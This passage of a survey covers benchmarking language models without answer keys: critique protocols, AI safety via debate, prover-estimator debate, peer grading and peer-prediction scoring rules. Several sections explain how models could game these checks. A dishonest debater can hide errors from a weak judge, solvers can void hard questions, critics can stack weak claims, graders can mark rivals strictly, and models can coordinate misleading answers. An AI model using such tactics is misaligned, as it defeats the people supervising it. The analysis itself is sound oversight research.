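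The ratings also predicted 92.2% of the results on questions that Marro and colleagues had held back, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the solver would win. The large gap between the two groups makes these results easier to predict too.

### Whether a weak adjudicator is good enough

Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, to simulate a future in which people are much weaker than the models they test. The ranking of authors never changed. The ranking of solvers either stayed the same or had a correlation of 0.976 with the original, because two neighboring models swapped places. On their project page, they infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

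This inference is weak because the adjudicator had little influence on the ranking. If the models replaced people only in the 44 disputes that had reached human adjudicators, they could change at most 2.3% of the results. If the models ruled on every critique, an adjudicator that upheld every critique would have been right about 96% of the time. A harder test would include many false critiques that sound convincing.

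Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested weak judges on programming and logic problems with known answers. The judge decided whether a stronger model's answer was correct, with or without a critic's opinion. Their score for the judge gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without checking it.

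The judges in that experiment ruled on whole answers, which is harder than ruling on one witness. But a witness is useful only if the adjudicator checks it, and Elasky and colleagues found that weak models often don't. They also found that more rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the exchange between critic and solver in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking may add little.

### What contradictions between surviving answers reveal

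If two surviving answers to a question contradict each other, at least one contains an error that nobody proved. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4-high, which was not a competitor, compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers. It found 160 (4.23%) incompatible.

This figure can differ from the share of surviving answers that are wrong. One wrong answer among six survivors produces five incompatible pairs out of fifteen. If all six make the same mistake, there are no incompatible pairs.

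GPT-3.5's surviving answers contradicted those of GPT-5.2 in 9 of 62 pairs, and there were also nine contradictions with each of the other three strong models. The strong models contradicted one another in only 3 of 1,570 pairs. Most likely, GPT-3.5 was wrong all nine times, so about one in seven of its surviving answers contained a missed error. The same reasoning suggests that about ten surviving answers from Llama 4 Maverick were wrong, along with six from Phi-4 and two or three from GPT-4o. Survival is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the model that gave it is often wrong.

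Marro and colleagues conclude that critics miss fewer errors as models improve, but the strong models made few errors to miss. GPT-5.4-high judged at least 96.7% of each strong model's answers to be correct. Harder questions would give the strong models more chances to make errors, including shared ones that this comparison can't detect.

Marro and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4-high agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's critiques. It agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's critiques, although GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of questions correctly. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, these rates appear to cover only critiques that alleged an error. Their F1 scores, which count both false alarms and missed errors, match what one would get if every critique in the sample had alleged an error. If so, the high rates show that alleged errors were usually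 real, but they don't measure how many errors the critics overlooked.

The overall totals are more reassuring, since on average across the eight models, GPT-5.4-high judged 65% of answers correct and solvers won 64.6% of the results. Missed errors and mistaken rulings could still cancel out in these totals. The comparison also treats GPT-5.4-high as a trusted judge, which the protocol was designed to avoid.

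### The incentive to void a question

A solver's rating falls if it fails a question, but not if a successful challenge removes the question. A failed challenge carries no penalty, so a solver that is likely to fail should challenge the question whenever the challenge has any chance of success. A successful challenge helps the solver even more if its rivals would have solved the question, because it also removes their wins.

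Several rules make false challenges harder to win. The challenger must supply a witness and identify the fault, models not involved in the dispute must agree unanimously, and a person settles disagreements. None of these rules penalizes a false challenge. With seven potential challengers, even rare mistakes by the adjudicators add up. If each challenger had an independent 2% chance of getting a sound question removed, the protocol would lose about 13% of its sound questions. Most of the losses would be hard questions, since solvers expect to fail those.

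A penalty for failed challenges would reduce the problem. If the penalty equaled the loss from failing a question, a solver certain to fail would gain from a challenge only when the challenge had a better than even chance of success. But solvers would also keep quiet about real faults they weren't sure they could prove.

Authors can also take risks, because a rejected question doesn't lower their rating. Marro and colleagues exclude faulty questions because their difficulty has no clear meaning and including them would distort the ratings. GPT-3.5 therefore received no direct penalty for failing to produce a valid question in 36 of 44 areas. In LivingArena, by contrast, an author loses a point for a rejected question.

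### The incentive to criticize everything

A critic that accepts an answer gives the solver a win, and it does no worse by criticizing the answer and failing. A critic playing only for points would therefore criticize every answer. In the experiment, critics accepted about two thirds of the answers, which is strong evidence that the models weren't playing to win. The critics' published prompts included an instruction to verify the answers but didn't mention points.

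Critics also have an incentive to make many weak claims, because a critique needs only one to succeed. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of succeeding, a critique with ten claims would succeed 65% of the time. Marro and colleagues allow adjudicators to reject a critique for making too many claims, but they had no reason to in the experiment. The rule may also miss a critique with five such claims, which would still succeed 41% of the time.

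Solvers never gain by conceding, because the adjudicators treat a concession as confirming the critique, but the solver that confused the two norms still conceded.

Marro and colleagues tested one change related to incentives. In a smaller experiment with two authors and seven solvers, they left out the warning to authors that rivals would check their answers. The resulting ranking of solvers correlated at 0.89 with the ranking under the standard prompt. This suggests that the solver ratings don't depend much on the warning, but it doesn't show whether the authors became more careless without it. The researchers did not train any model to win or test whether solvers would try to void hard questions or critics would dispute correct answers.

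### Debate as a way to supervise stronger systems

The idea of settling a large question by ruling on a small part of it comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue for opposing answers before a human judge and rewarding the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say researchers must test in each setting.

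One of their examples is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26. Her opponent, Bob, asks for the count in each half. The true counts are 15 up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100. If Alice's counts add up to 26, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count and asks her to split it again. After at most seven splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks that number.

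With this method, the judge never has to count the primes. An efficient algorithm can solve the problems in the class P and check solutions to those in the class NP. Irving and colleagues proved that an efficient judge of a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems solvable with modest memory but enormous amounts of time. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. For very large ranges, Bob might need an impossible amount of computation to know which of Alice's counts was wrong.

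*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives debate protocols for many problems. In these protocols, the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human rulings stays constant however long the argument is. For example, a person supervising a model that drafts contracts would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

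Marro and colleagues cite this result as theoretical support for having adjudicators rule on narrow claims. But the result holds only if the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a follow-up, studies similar protocols with one model and no opponent.

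### Errors that nobody can locate

Debaters can avoid writing out the whole argument by dividing it into smaller claims and expanding only the ones in dispute, as in the prime example. But a dishonest debater can then divide a false argument so that its opponent knows there is an error but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To identify a false one, the honest debater would have to find a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for numbers that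 large. For a small number such as 1681, one could try every number up to 41.

Choosing claims at random doesn't help much. If one claim in ten is false at each of three levels, a random search reaches the error about once in 1,000 debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that arguments with errors this hard to find arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem is not limited to cryptography.

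Critique-Resilient Benchmarking is less exposed to the problem in the factoring case, because a critic doesn't have to locate the faulty step. An adjudicator can check the result of the Miller–Rabin test, which contradicts the solver's conclusion. A critic could also submit an obscurity claim, which the rules allow against a computation that nobody can check in a reasonable time. The problem remains when the critic has only a justified suspicion, or when the solver's conclusion is true but its long proof contains a hidden flaw. If critics can win obscurity claims against long arguments, some correct answers will lose too.

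### Prover-estimator debate and its assumptions

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the opponent doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice chooses one to divide further and predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. In each round, she gains if Bob's new probabilities differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other. In the last round, a human ruling replaces Bob's new probabilities.

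Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says Bob's probability is too low, and a person rules on whether the claim is true. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten claims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

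The guarantee that an honest prover can win has two main assumptions. The first is that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim in its argument. The second is stability, which means small doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

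Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten essential steps, any one error breaks the proof, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10. When ρ is 10, an argument with ten claims at each level also has 1,000 final steps, so the debate saves nothing over checking them all.

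If an argument isn't stable, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may lose too. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also depends on people ruling correctly on the final claims.

The computation the estimator needs is another limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as comparable to the prover's, but their bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. They prove that a good estimator exists, but their construction uses the true answers, so it doesn't provide a way to build one. A good estimator would have to be found through training, and the paper reports no experiments.

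The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper also contained an error, which came from the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition.

Marro and colleagues tested their protocol on mathematics, where stability is most doubtful because a proof can fail at a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

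## The competitors grade one another's answers

In peer grading, each competitor gives its opinion of the others' whole answers, and the organizers pool the opinions. Unlike a critique, which wins only if it identifies a particular error, peer grading works on any answer that a model can read, including answers whose faults nobody could prove.

### From answers to pooled grades

All the models answer the same questions, then grade the answers in shuffled order without seeing which model wrote each one. Shuffling matters because models tend to favor answers in certain positions, such as the first.

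Protocols differ in what a grader submits. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, graders submit a full ranking of the answers, while in *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) they score each answer from 1 to 10. In PiCO, an earlier method, graders only choose the better of two answers. Many protocols exclude the grade a model gives itself.

Borda points are a simple way to pool rankings. *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used them for mathematics, where a grader gives 6 points to the best answer, 5 to the next, and so on. But Borda points can contradict a majority of the graders. Suppose three of five graders rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, B wins with 7 points to A's 6, although most graders prefer A to B.

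The Kemeny–Young method picks the order that causes the fewest disagreements with the graders over pairs of answers. In the example, the order A, B, C causes four disagreements, because two graders put both B and C above A. The order B, A, C causes five, so A wins.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* compares these methods by how closely their rankings of six models match the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The models came from the GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 families, all since superseded. On a set of general questions, the median correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking was 0.57 for Kemeny–Young, 0.51 for Borda points and 0.37 for the best single grader. The mean correlations were closer, at 0.37, 0.30 and 0.31, and Borda points did no better than the best single grader.

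Averaging over many questions helped much more than pooling the grades on a single question. Over a whole set of school mathematics problems, the Kemeny–Young ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human votes. But votes measure popularity rather than correctness. Ranking the models by their share of correct answers on the same problems gave a correlation of only 0.32 with the votes.

In full peer grading, the number of grades rises with the square of the number of models, but fewer grades may be enough. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, the results barely changed when each grader ranked three answers instead of six. Guo and colleagues recovered the same mathematics ranking from a random 30% of their comparisons.

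### Giving better models more say

Equal votes make sense if the graders are about equally good. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, proposed Peer Rank, which gives more weight to graders whose own answers score well. The scores and weights depend on each other, so the calculation has to be repeated until both stabilize.

A simplified version with three models shows the effect. Each model marks the other two out of ten:

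| Grader | Mark for A | Mark for B | Mark for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 4 |
| B | 9 | – | 5 |
| C | 5 | 8 | – |

With equal weights, A scores 7, B scores 7.5 and C scores 4.5. In the next round, each model's score becomes its weight as a grader:

A = (7.5 × 9 + 4.5 × 5) / (7.5 + 4.5) = 7.50

B = (7 × 7 + 4.5 × 8) / (7 + 4.5) = 7.39

C = (7 × 4 + 7.5 × 5) / (7 + 7.5) = 4.52

A overtakes B because C, which preferred B, now counts for less. Another round changes each score by only about 0.02.

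Weighting each model's grades by the marks it receives assumes that models that give better answers are also better graders. If a model with low marks grades a competitor more accurately than the others do, giving its grade less weight makes the ranking worse. The assumption also fails when the leading models share an error. A model that avoids the error then gets low marks for its correct answers, and those low marks reduce its influence as a grader.

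*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns the assumption into a rule for choosing the weights. Each time a grader prefers an answer, the model that wrote it gains points equal to the grader's weight. PiCO then searches for the weights that correlate most strongly with the resulting scores, so that the models with the largest weights also score highest. It also removes the lowest-scoring graders one at a time until 60% of all graders are gone.

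Ning and colleagues tested PiCO on fifteen early models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Vicuna-13B. On Chatbot Arena data, its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for Peer Rank and 0.76 for simple majority voting. On two other datasets, it beat Peer Rank by 0.03.

PiCO also tested the assumption that better answerers are better graders, by taking the weights directly from the human ranking. On the Chatbot Arena data, giving the best models the most weight produced a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for equal weights and 0.72 for giving the worst models the most weight. Better answerers were therefore better graders in this group, but favoring them added only 0.01 or 0.02 over equal weights on each dataset. The weights that PiCO learned did much better than those based on the human ranking, so most of their advantage must come from something else, probably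 from giving the worst graders almost no weight.

PiCO's rule can also have more than one solution. Suppose the models form two camps, and each camp prefers its own answers. Giving nearly all the weight to either camp puts that camp on top, and the weights then match the scores. The rule offers no way to determine which camp is right. Ning and colleagues repeated the search 1,000 times and found that the weights converged, which suggests that their fifteen models didn't divide this way.

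*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* treats a model's grading ability separately from its answering ability. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula with a number for each grader that measures how closely the grader's choices follow differences in quality. This number is close to zero for a grader that chooses at random. The method estimates these numbers together with the quality of the models, so a good grader can keep its influence even if its own answers are poor. However, because the method has no reference answers, it can estimate a grader's reliability only from how well that grader's choices fit with those of the other graders.

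### Finding the weakest of three

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar et al., 2024) starts from the observation that an expert and a knowledgeable person can both recognize a novice. Its method takes three models at a time and has each one compare the other two. If C is the weakest, A should prefer B's answers to C's, and B should prefer A's answers to C's. C then has two votes against it, and its own vote can't change that because it only compares A with B.

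Suppose A and B each independently recognize C as the weaker model 90% of the time, and C guesses. A majority then votes for C 81% of the time and for the wrong model 10% of the time. The votes split evenly the remaining 9% of the time.

The method is less reliable when one model is an expert and the other two are novices, because the novices can outvote the expert. For example, they may share a misconception and so prefer each other's answers to the expert's.

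To rank a longer list, the greedy version of the method starts with any three models, then repeatedly removes the weakest and brings in the next model until only two remain. The same procedure then ranks the removed models, again two at a time. The method picks one of the first two survivors at random as the best model and uses it to decide the order within the later pairs. The random choice is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know which of the top two models is better. A second version considers every group of three and gives some votes more weight than others.

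Dhurandhar and colleagues found that their methods reliably recovered the true rankings on summarization, multiple-choice questions and dialogue. *ReasonerRank* (2025) presents a newer method that did better than triplet ranking, majority voting and peer review in its experiments.

### Whether peer scores track correctness

Agents-as-Peers, first released as PeerRank, is a more recent test of peer grading. Margalit and colleagues ran it in January 2026 with twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since superseded them. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 questions and graded every answer. The main ranking used 55,440 grades, with names hidden, order shuffled and self-grades left out.

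To check whether the grades tracked correctness, the researchers also had the models grade answers to questions from two tests with answer keys. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the models' average peer scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their accuracy. On 611 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the correlation was 0.87. The scores that models gave themselves had a correlation of only 0.54 with accuracy on TruthfulQA. Both tests are public, so the graders may have seen the answers in training.

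Peer scores were less reliable for individual answers. One of the researchers rated answers to some of the models' own questions, and on 540 of them the ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the average peer score. The ratings are one person's opinion, but the result fits *LLMs Judge Themselves*, where pooled grades ranked models much better over many questions than on a single one.

The graders had no web access, so they had little chance of catching errors about recent events. Of the 57 answers that the researcher rated below 7, 34 contained wrong or incomplete information about current events. Eleven of these accepted a false premise about a conference.

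Different models also wrote some of the same questions. Six wrote the same puzzle about five machines making widgets, and removing repeats and paraphrases left 346 distinct questions. Every model answered the repeats, so they favored no model directly, but they gave some problems too much influence on the ranking.

### How much the conditions of grading matter

Margalit and colleagues repeated the grading, changing one condition at a time. Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, though a few scored them about the same or lower. Showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

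When the order of the answers was fixed, the model in the first position scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the answers were shuffled. No later position lowered a model's score by more than 0.16 points. Each model always had the same position in the fixed order, so part of the 0.39-point increase may be due to the first model's answers rather than its position.

Graders also differed in severity, and the models with the highest scores tended to give the lowest grades (a correlation of −0.69). This is only weak evidence that better models are stricter, because each grader's average excludes its own answers, so the best model's average covers a weaker set of answers than any other grader's. If all twelve graders had agreed on every mark, the correlation would have been exactly −1.

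A strict grader gains a small advantage. If one of the twelve models marks every rival a point lower than the others do, each rival's average falls by about 0.09 points, while the strict grader's own average stays the same. A model could do this deliberately to win, but these models were only following grading instructions. Correcting for strictness moved no model by more than two places and left the top five unchanged.

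The choice of pooling method made more difference. When the researchers converted the same grades into Elo ratings, the rank correlation with the original ranking was only 0.76. This shows that a model's exact place can depend on an arbitrary choice, but not that the original ranking was wrong, because their Elo calculation depends on the order in which it processes the comparisons.

### League of LLMs and the OpenAI family

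Guo and colleagues held a similar contest with eight models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, o3-mini, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each round, every model wrote one question for the other seven. There were five rounds in mathematics and five in programming, where graders gave scores out of 100 instead of ranks. Gemini came first in both subjects and Qwen came last.

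The graders saw a reference answer by the question's author, so the contest had a kind of answer key, written by a competitor. One of Gemini's questions shows the risk of this. It takes the series a₁/1^s + a₂/2^s + a₃/3^s + ..., where aₙ is +1 if the base-3 digits of n add up to an even number and −1 if they add up to an odd number. It then asks for the value at s = 0, which requires extending the series beyond where it converges. Guo and colleagues present this as a professional-level question. But the sum of a number's base-3 digits is odd exactly when the number is odd, so the signs alternate and the answer is −1/2.

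Gemini's reference answer is a long expression with an infinite sum of logarithms. It equals −1/2, but this is hard to see, so a grader could easily mark a solver's −1/2 wrong. At least three people checked each question and reference answer and found no faulty ones. Guo and colleagues repeated the grading without the reference answers, and the ranking stayed largely the same.

As evidence that the rankings are stable, the paper reports a "top-k consistency" in mathematics of 70.7% for the top four models and 43.3% for first place alone. It describes this as stability across the five rounds, but the figures seem to measure how far pairs of graders agreed on the same question. The reported figure for the top six is 84.0%, almost exactly what the rules produce automatically when graders list six answers and leave out their own. If the figures do measure agreement between graders, random rankings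 would score about 56% for the top four and perfect agreement about 80%, so 70.7% shows moderate agreement.

In programming, the three OpenAI models gave one another an average of 79.9 points and the other models 70.9. Guo and colleagues suggest that the nine-point gap may reflect favoritism, shared style or the strength of OpenAI's models. Their published scores for each pair of models show that strength explains most of it. The five graders from other companies also scored the OpenAI models seven points higher on average (76.5 versus 69.5), which leaves only about two points for favoritism. The two DeepSeek models favored each other by less than one point.

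### Self-preference

A model may grade its own answer highly because the answer is good. To separate self-preference from quality, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two outside models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25.

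Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by others. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if it chose its own answer both times. They measured bias by subtracting a baseline from the rate of these preferences. The baseline was how often the model chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

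Eight of the twenty models favored themselves, nine favored other models, and three showed no significant bias. An organizer therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed amount from every self-grade.

Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline also removes a model's general preference for certain styles, but it can't remove all of it. If most models liked LongCat's style, LongCat would appear biased even though it judged its answers as everyone else did. Margalit and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing self-grades with peers' grades for the same answers, but that comparison can't distinguish self-preference from leniency. Two answers with equal scores also may not be equally good. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equal.

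The evidence on whether stronger models are less biased is mixed. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used trusted reference judgments to account for quality, found less self-preference in larger models. Part of its evidence comes from different sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. Greater size may reduce the bias within a model family, while differences between developers may hide the effect in a group of models from several developers.

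Hiding the names does not solve the problem, because leading models can distinguish their own answers from others' without labels, as Mahbub and Feng note in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, but that paraphrasing away all traces of style could reverse that effect. Yang and colleagues asked four of the most biased models to choose an answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

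Self-grades are easy to leave out, and pooling already weakens their effect. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.0 on general questions, while its peers gave it 3.9. All six models ranked themselves better than their peers did on those questions, though two ranked themselves worse in mathematics. After Kemeny–Young pooling, including self-rankings changed each model's average rank by at most about 0.3 places on the three main question sets. A preference for related models is harder to remove, because leaving out all grades within a family would leave some models with fewer graders than others.

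### Good answerers that grade badly

Yang and colleagues also tested whether their twenty models could recognize a clearly better answer. Each model compared 100 pairs of answers in which the outside models had scored one at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose it only 55% of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 51%, about the same as guessing. Kimi-Linear-48B, a smaller model from the same company as Kimi-K2-Thinking, chose it 85% of the time.

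An earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 came second in mathematics in League of LLMs. Peer Rank would give the grades of a model with a result like that one of the highest weights, even if it graded no better than chance.

The test may understate what these two models can do. On pairs of equally good answers by other models, each chose the same answer in both orders only about a fifth of the time, so their choices depended mostly on position. The prompt also asked for a single letter, which may not suit models built to reason at length first. But a grader that fails because of the prompt still adds noise to the ranking, and someone who saw only its own good answers would not notice the problem.

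A short grading test before the contest would catch such failures, but someone has to supply pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this, so their choice of graders depended on trusting those two models as judges.

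## The theory of peer prediction, which rewards answers that help predict other answers

In peer prediction, the competitors only answer questions, without grades or critiques, and they earn points according to how their answers relate statistically to the others' answers. Economists and computer scientists developed most of the theory to get people's honest opinions on questions with no correct answer, such as how good a film or restaurant is.

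### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule rewards two participants whenever their answers match. Both can then collect the full reward by answering "yes" to every question without reading them.

Rewarding agreement also discourages a participant from reporting something that others are likely to miss. Suppose two models check proofs, half of which contain an error. Each model passes every sound proof and detects the error in 40% of faulty ones, independently of the other model. When one model finds an error, the other has a 60% chance of missing it, so the first is more likely to be rewarded for calling the proof sound than for reporting the error.

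Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that rewarding agreement makes honesty the best choice if, whichever answer a participant holds, its peer is most likely to hold the same one. The proof checkers don't meet this condition. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* to the consensus game, in which one language model answers, another judges the answer, and both are rewarded when they agree. The judge can get a higher reward by approving an answer it believes is wrong.

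### The logarithmic rule

The rule that Qiu and colleagues applied to language models has three roles. The source gives the answer that the rule scores. The target gives another answer to the same question. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, before and after seeing the source's. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The score is positive if the source's answer led the expert to give the target's answer a higher probability. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average score as a source.

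Suppose the correct answer to a question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Two models, the source and the target, each answer correctly 80% of the time, independently given the truth. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. An expert given these figures assigns a 50% chance to the target answering "yes", and raises it to 68% if the source answers "yes". Agreement therefore scores ln(0.68/0.5), or +0.31, and disagreement scores ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45.

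If the target is honest and the expert assumes that the source is honest too, the source's average score depends only on how often it agrees with the target:

| What the source reports | Chance of agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | 68% | +0.07 |
| A constant or random answer | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of its own answer | 32% | −0.21 |

A random answer loses points because the expert treats it as evidence and makes worse predictions.

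The rule also rewards reporting an error in a proof. A model that has found one can expect to score about +0.10 for reporting it and −0.08 for hiding it, even though the other model will disagree with the report more often than not. Agreeing that a proof is faulty scores 0.69, while agreeing that it is sound scores only 0.06, because the expert expected most proofs to pass.

The expert also needs an incentive. Qiu and colleagues reward it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the target's actual answer. If it estimates a 68% chance that the two models will agree, its expected score is −0.63 for reporting 68% and −0.81 for reporting 90%. A rule that gives the highest average score for reporting one's real beliefs is called a proper scoring rule.

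### When everyone gives misleading answers

Suppose both models swap "yes" and "no" in every answer, and the expert knows it. They still agree 68% of the time, and the expert can predict one model's answer from the other's as well as before, so they earn the same +0.07 as honest models. A model that went back to honest answers on its own would lose points, so swapping is also an equilibrium. To tell which equilibrium the models are in, somebody would need information beyond the models' answers, such as the correct answers to a few of the questions.

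The expert's knowledge matters more if both models always say "yes". An expert that knows this is certain of the target's answer before it sees the source's, so both models score zero. An expert that believes they are honest gives each model +0.31 every time, more than four times what they would get by answering honestly. The logarithmic rule therefore stops this trick, which defeats plain agreement, only if the expert knows about it.

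The basic theorem of Qiu and colleagues is that no equilibrium rewards anyone more than the honest one does. The theorem treats the experts as players too, and in an equilibrium they know how the participants are answering. A language model acting as the expert may not detect that the participants have started to coordinate, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The second theorem, which allows participants and experts to hold different beliefs about how the answers are related, needs a large group. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε on average by being dishonest, provided that the participants and the experts each number at least

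(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, and I₀ is the largest absolute score that a pair of answers can produce. L₀ is the largest log ratio between the probabilities that two members of the group give to the same answer, which measures how much their beliefs differ. For a yes/no question like the one above, reasonable values are I₀ = 0.5, L₀ = 0.2 and ε = δ = 0.05, for which the formula requires about 900 participants and 900 experts. Even with that many, a dishonest participant might gain 0.05, close to the 0.07 that an honest participant earns.

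If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the same values require a far larger group, with more than a million participants. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it for a contest among a dozen models.

### Why altering an answer cannot make it more informative

When the expert's probabilities are correct, the average logarithmic score equals the Shannon mutual information between the two answers, X and Y:

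I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. It is zero if the answers are unrelated, and it grows as one answer becomes a better predictor of the other.

Altering an answer before submitting it can't make it a better guide to the peer's answer, because anyone who had the original could make the same alteration. Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality. In the yes/no example, a model that reverses a random quarter of its answers agrees with its peer 59% of the time instead of 68%, and the mutual information falls from 0.066 to 0.016.

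If the average payment equals a measure with this property, a participant can never gain by altering its answers. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) calls any such measure a mutual information if it is also zero for unrelated answers. Shannon's formula is one example, and researchers have looked for others that are easier to turn into payments.

The inequality covers only alterations that use the participant's own answer and perhaps some random numbers. It doesn't apply if participants communicate, or if they base their reports on something else they can both see. It also doesn't show whether the original answer was true. In this theory, an honest participant reports what it privately concluded, even if that conclusion is wrong.

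### Scoring a single question

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) introduced the method. Each rater reports only an opinion. The system works out what someone with that opinion should expect another rater to report, and applies a proper scoring rule to this prediction. In the yes/no example, saying "yes" amounts to predicting a 68% chance that the other rater will say "yes". A rater who believes "yes" but says "no" submits a prediction they consider wrong, so honesty is the best choice if the other rater is honest.

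The logarithmic rule works in the same way. It also subtracts log P(target's answer), but the source can't influence that term, so the subtraction doesn't change what the source should report.

One question and two raters are enough for this method, but the organizer must know in advance how the raters' opinions are related, and the raters must share that knowledge. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without the organizer's knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

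log(actual share of respondents / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 30% of respondents say they dislike a popular film, and the geometric mean of respondents' predictions for that share is 20%. "Dislike" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41. The other 70% say they like it, and the mean prediction for that share is 78%, so "like" scores −0.11. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than respondents predicted.

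Respondents expect honest answers to score better because they reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who dislikes a film will tend to think dislike is more common than the average respondent predicts, and so will expect "dislike" to score well. This holds even if they are sure they are in the minority. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

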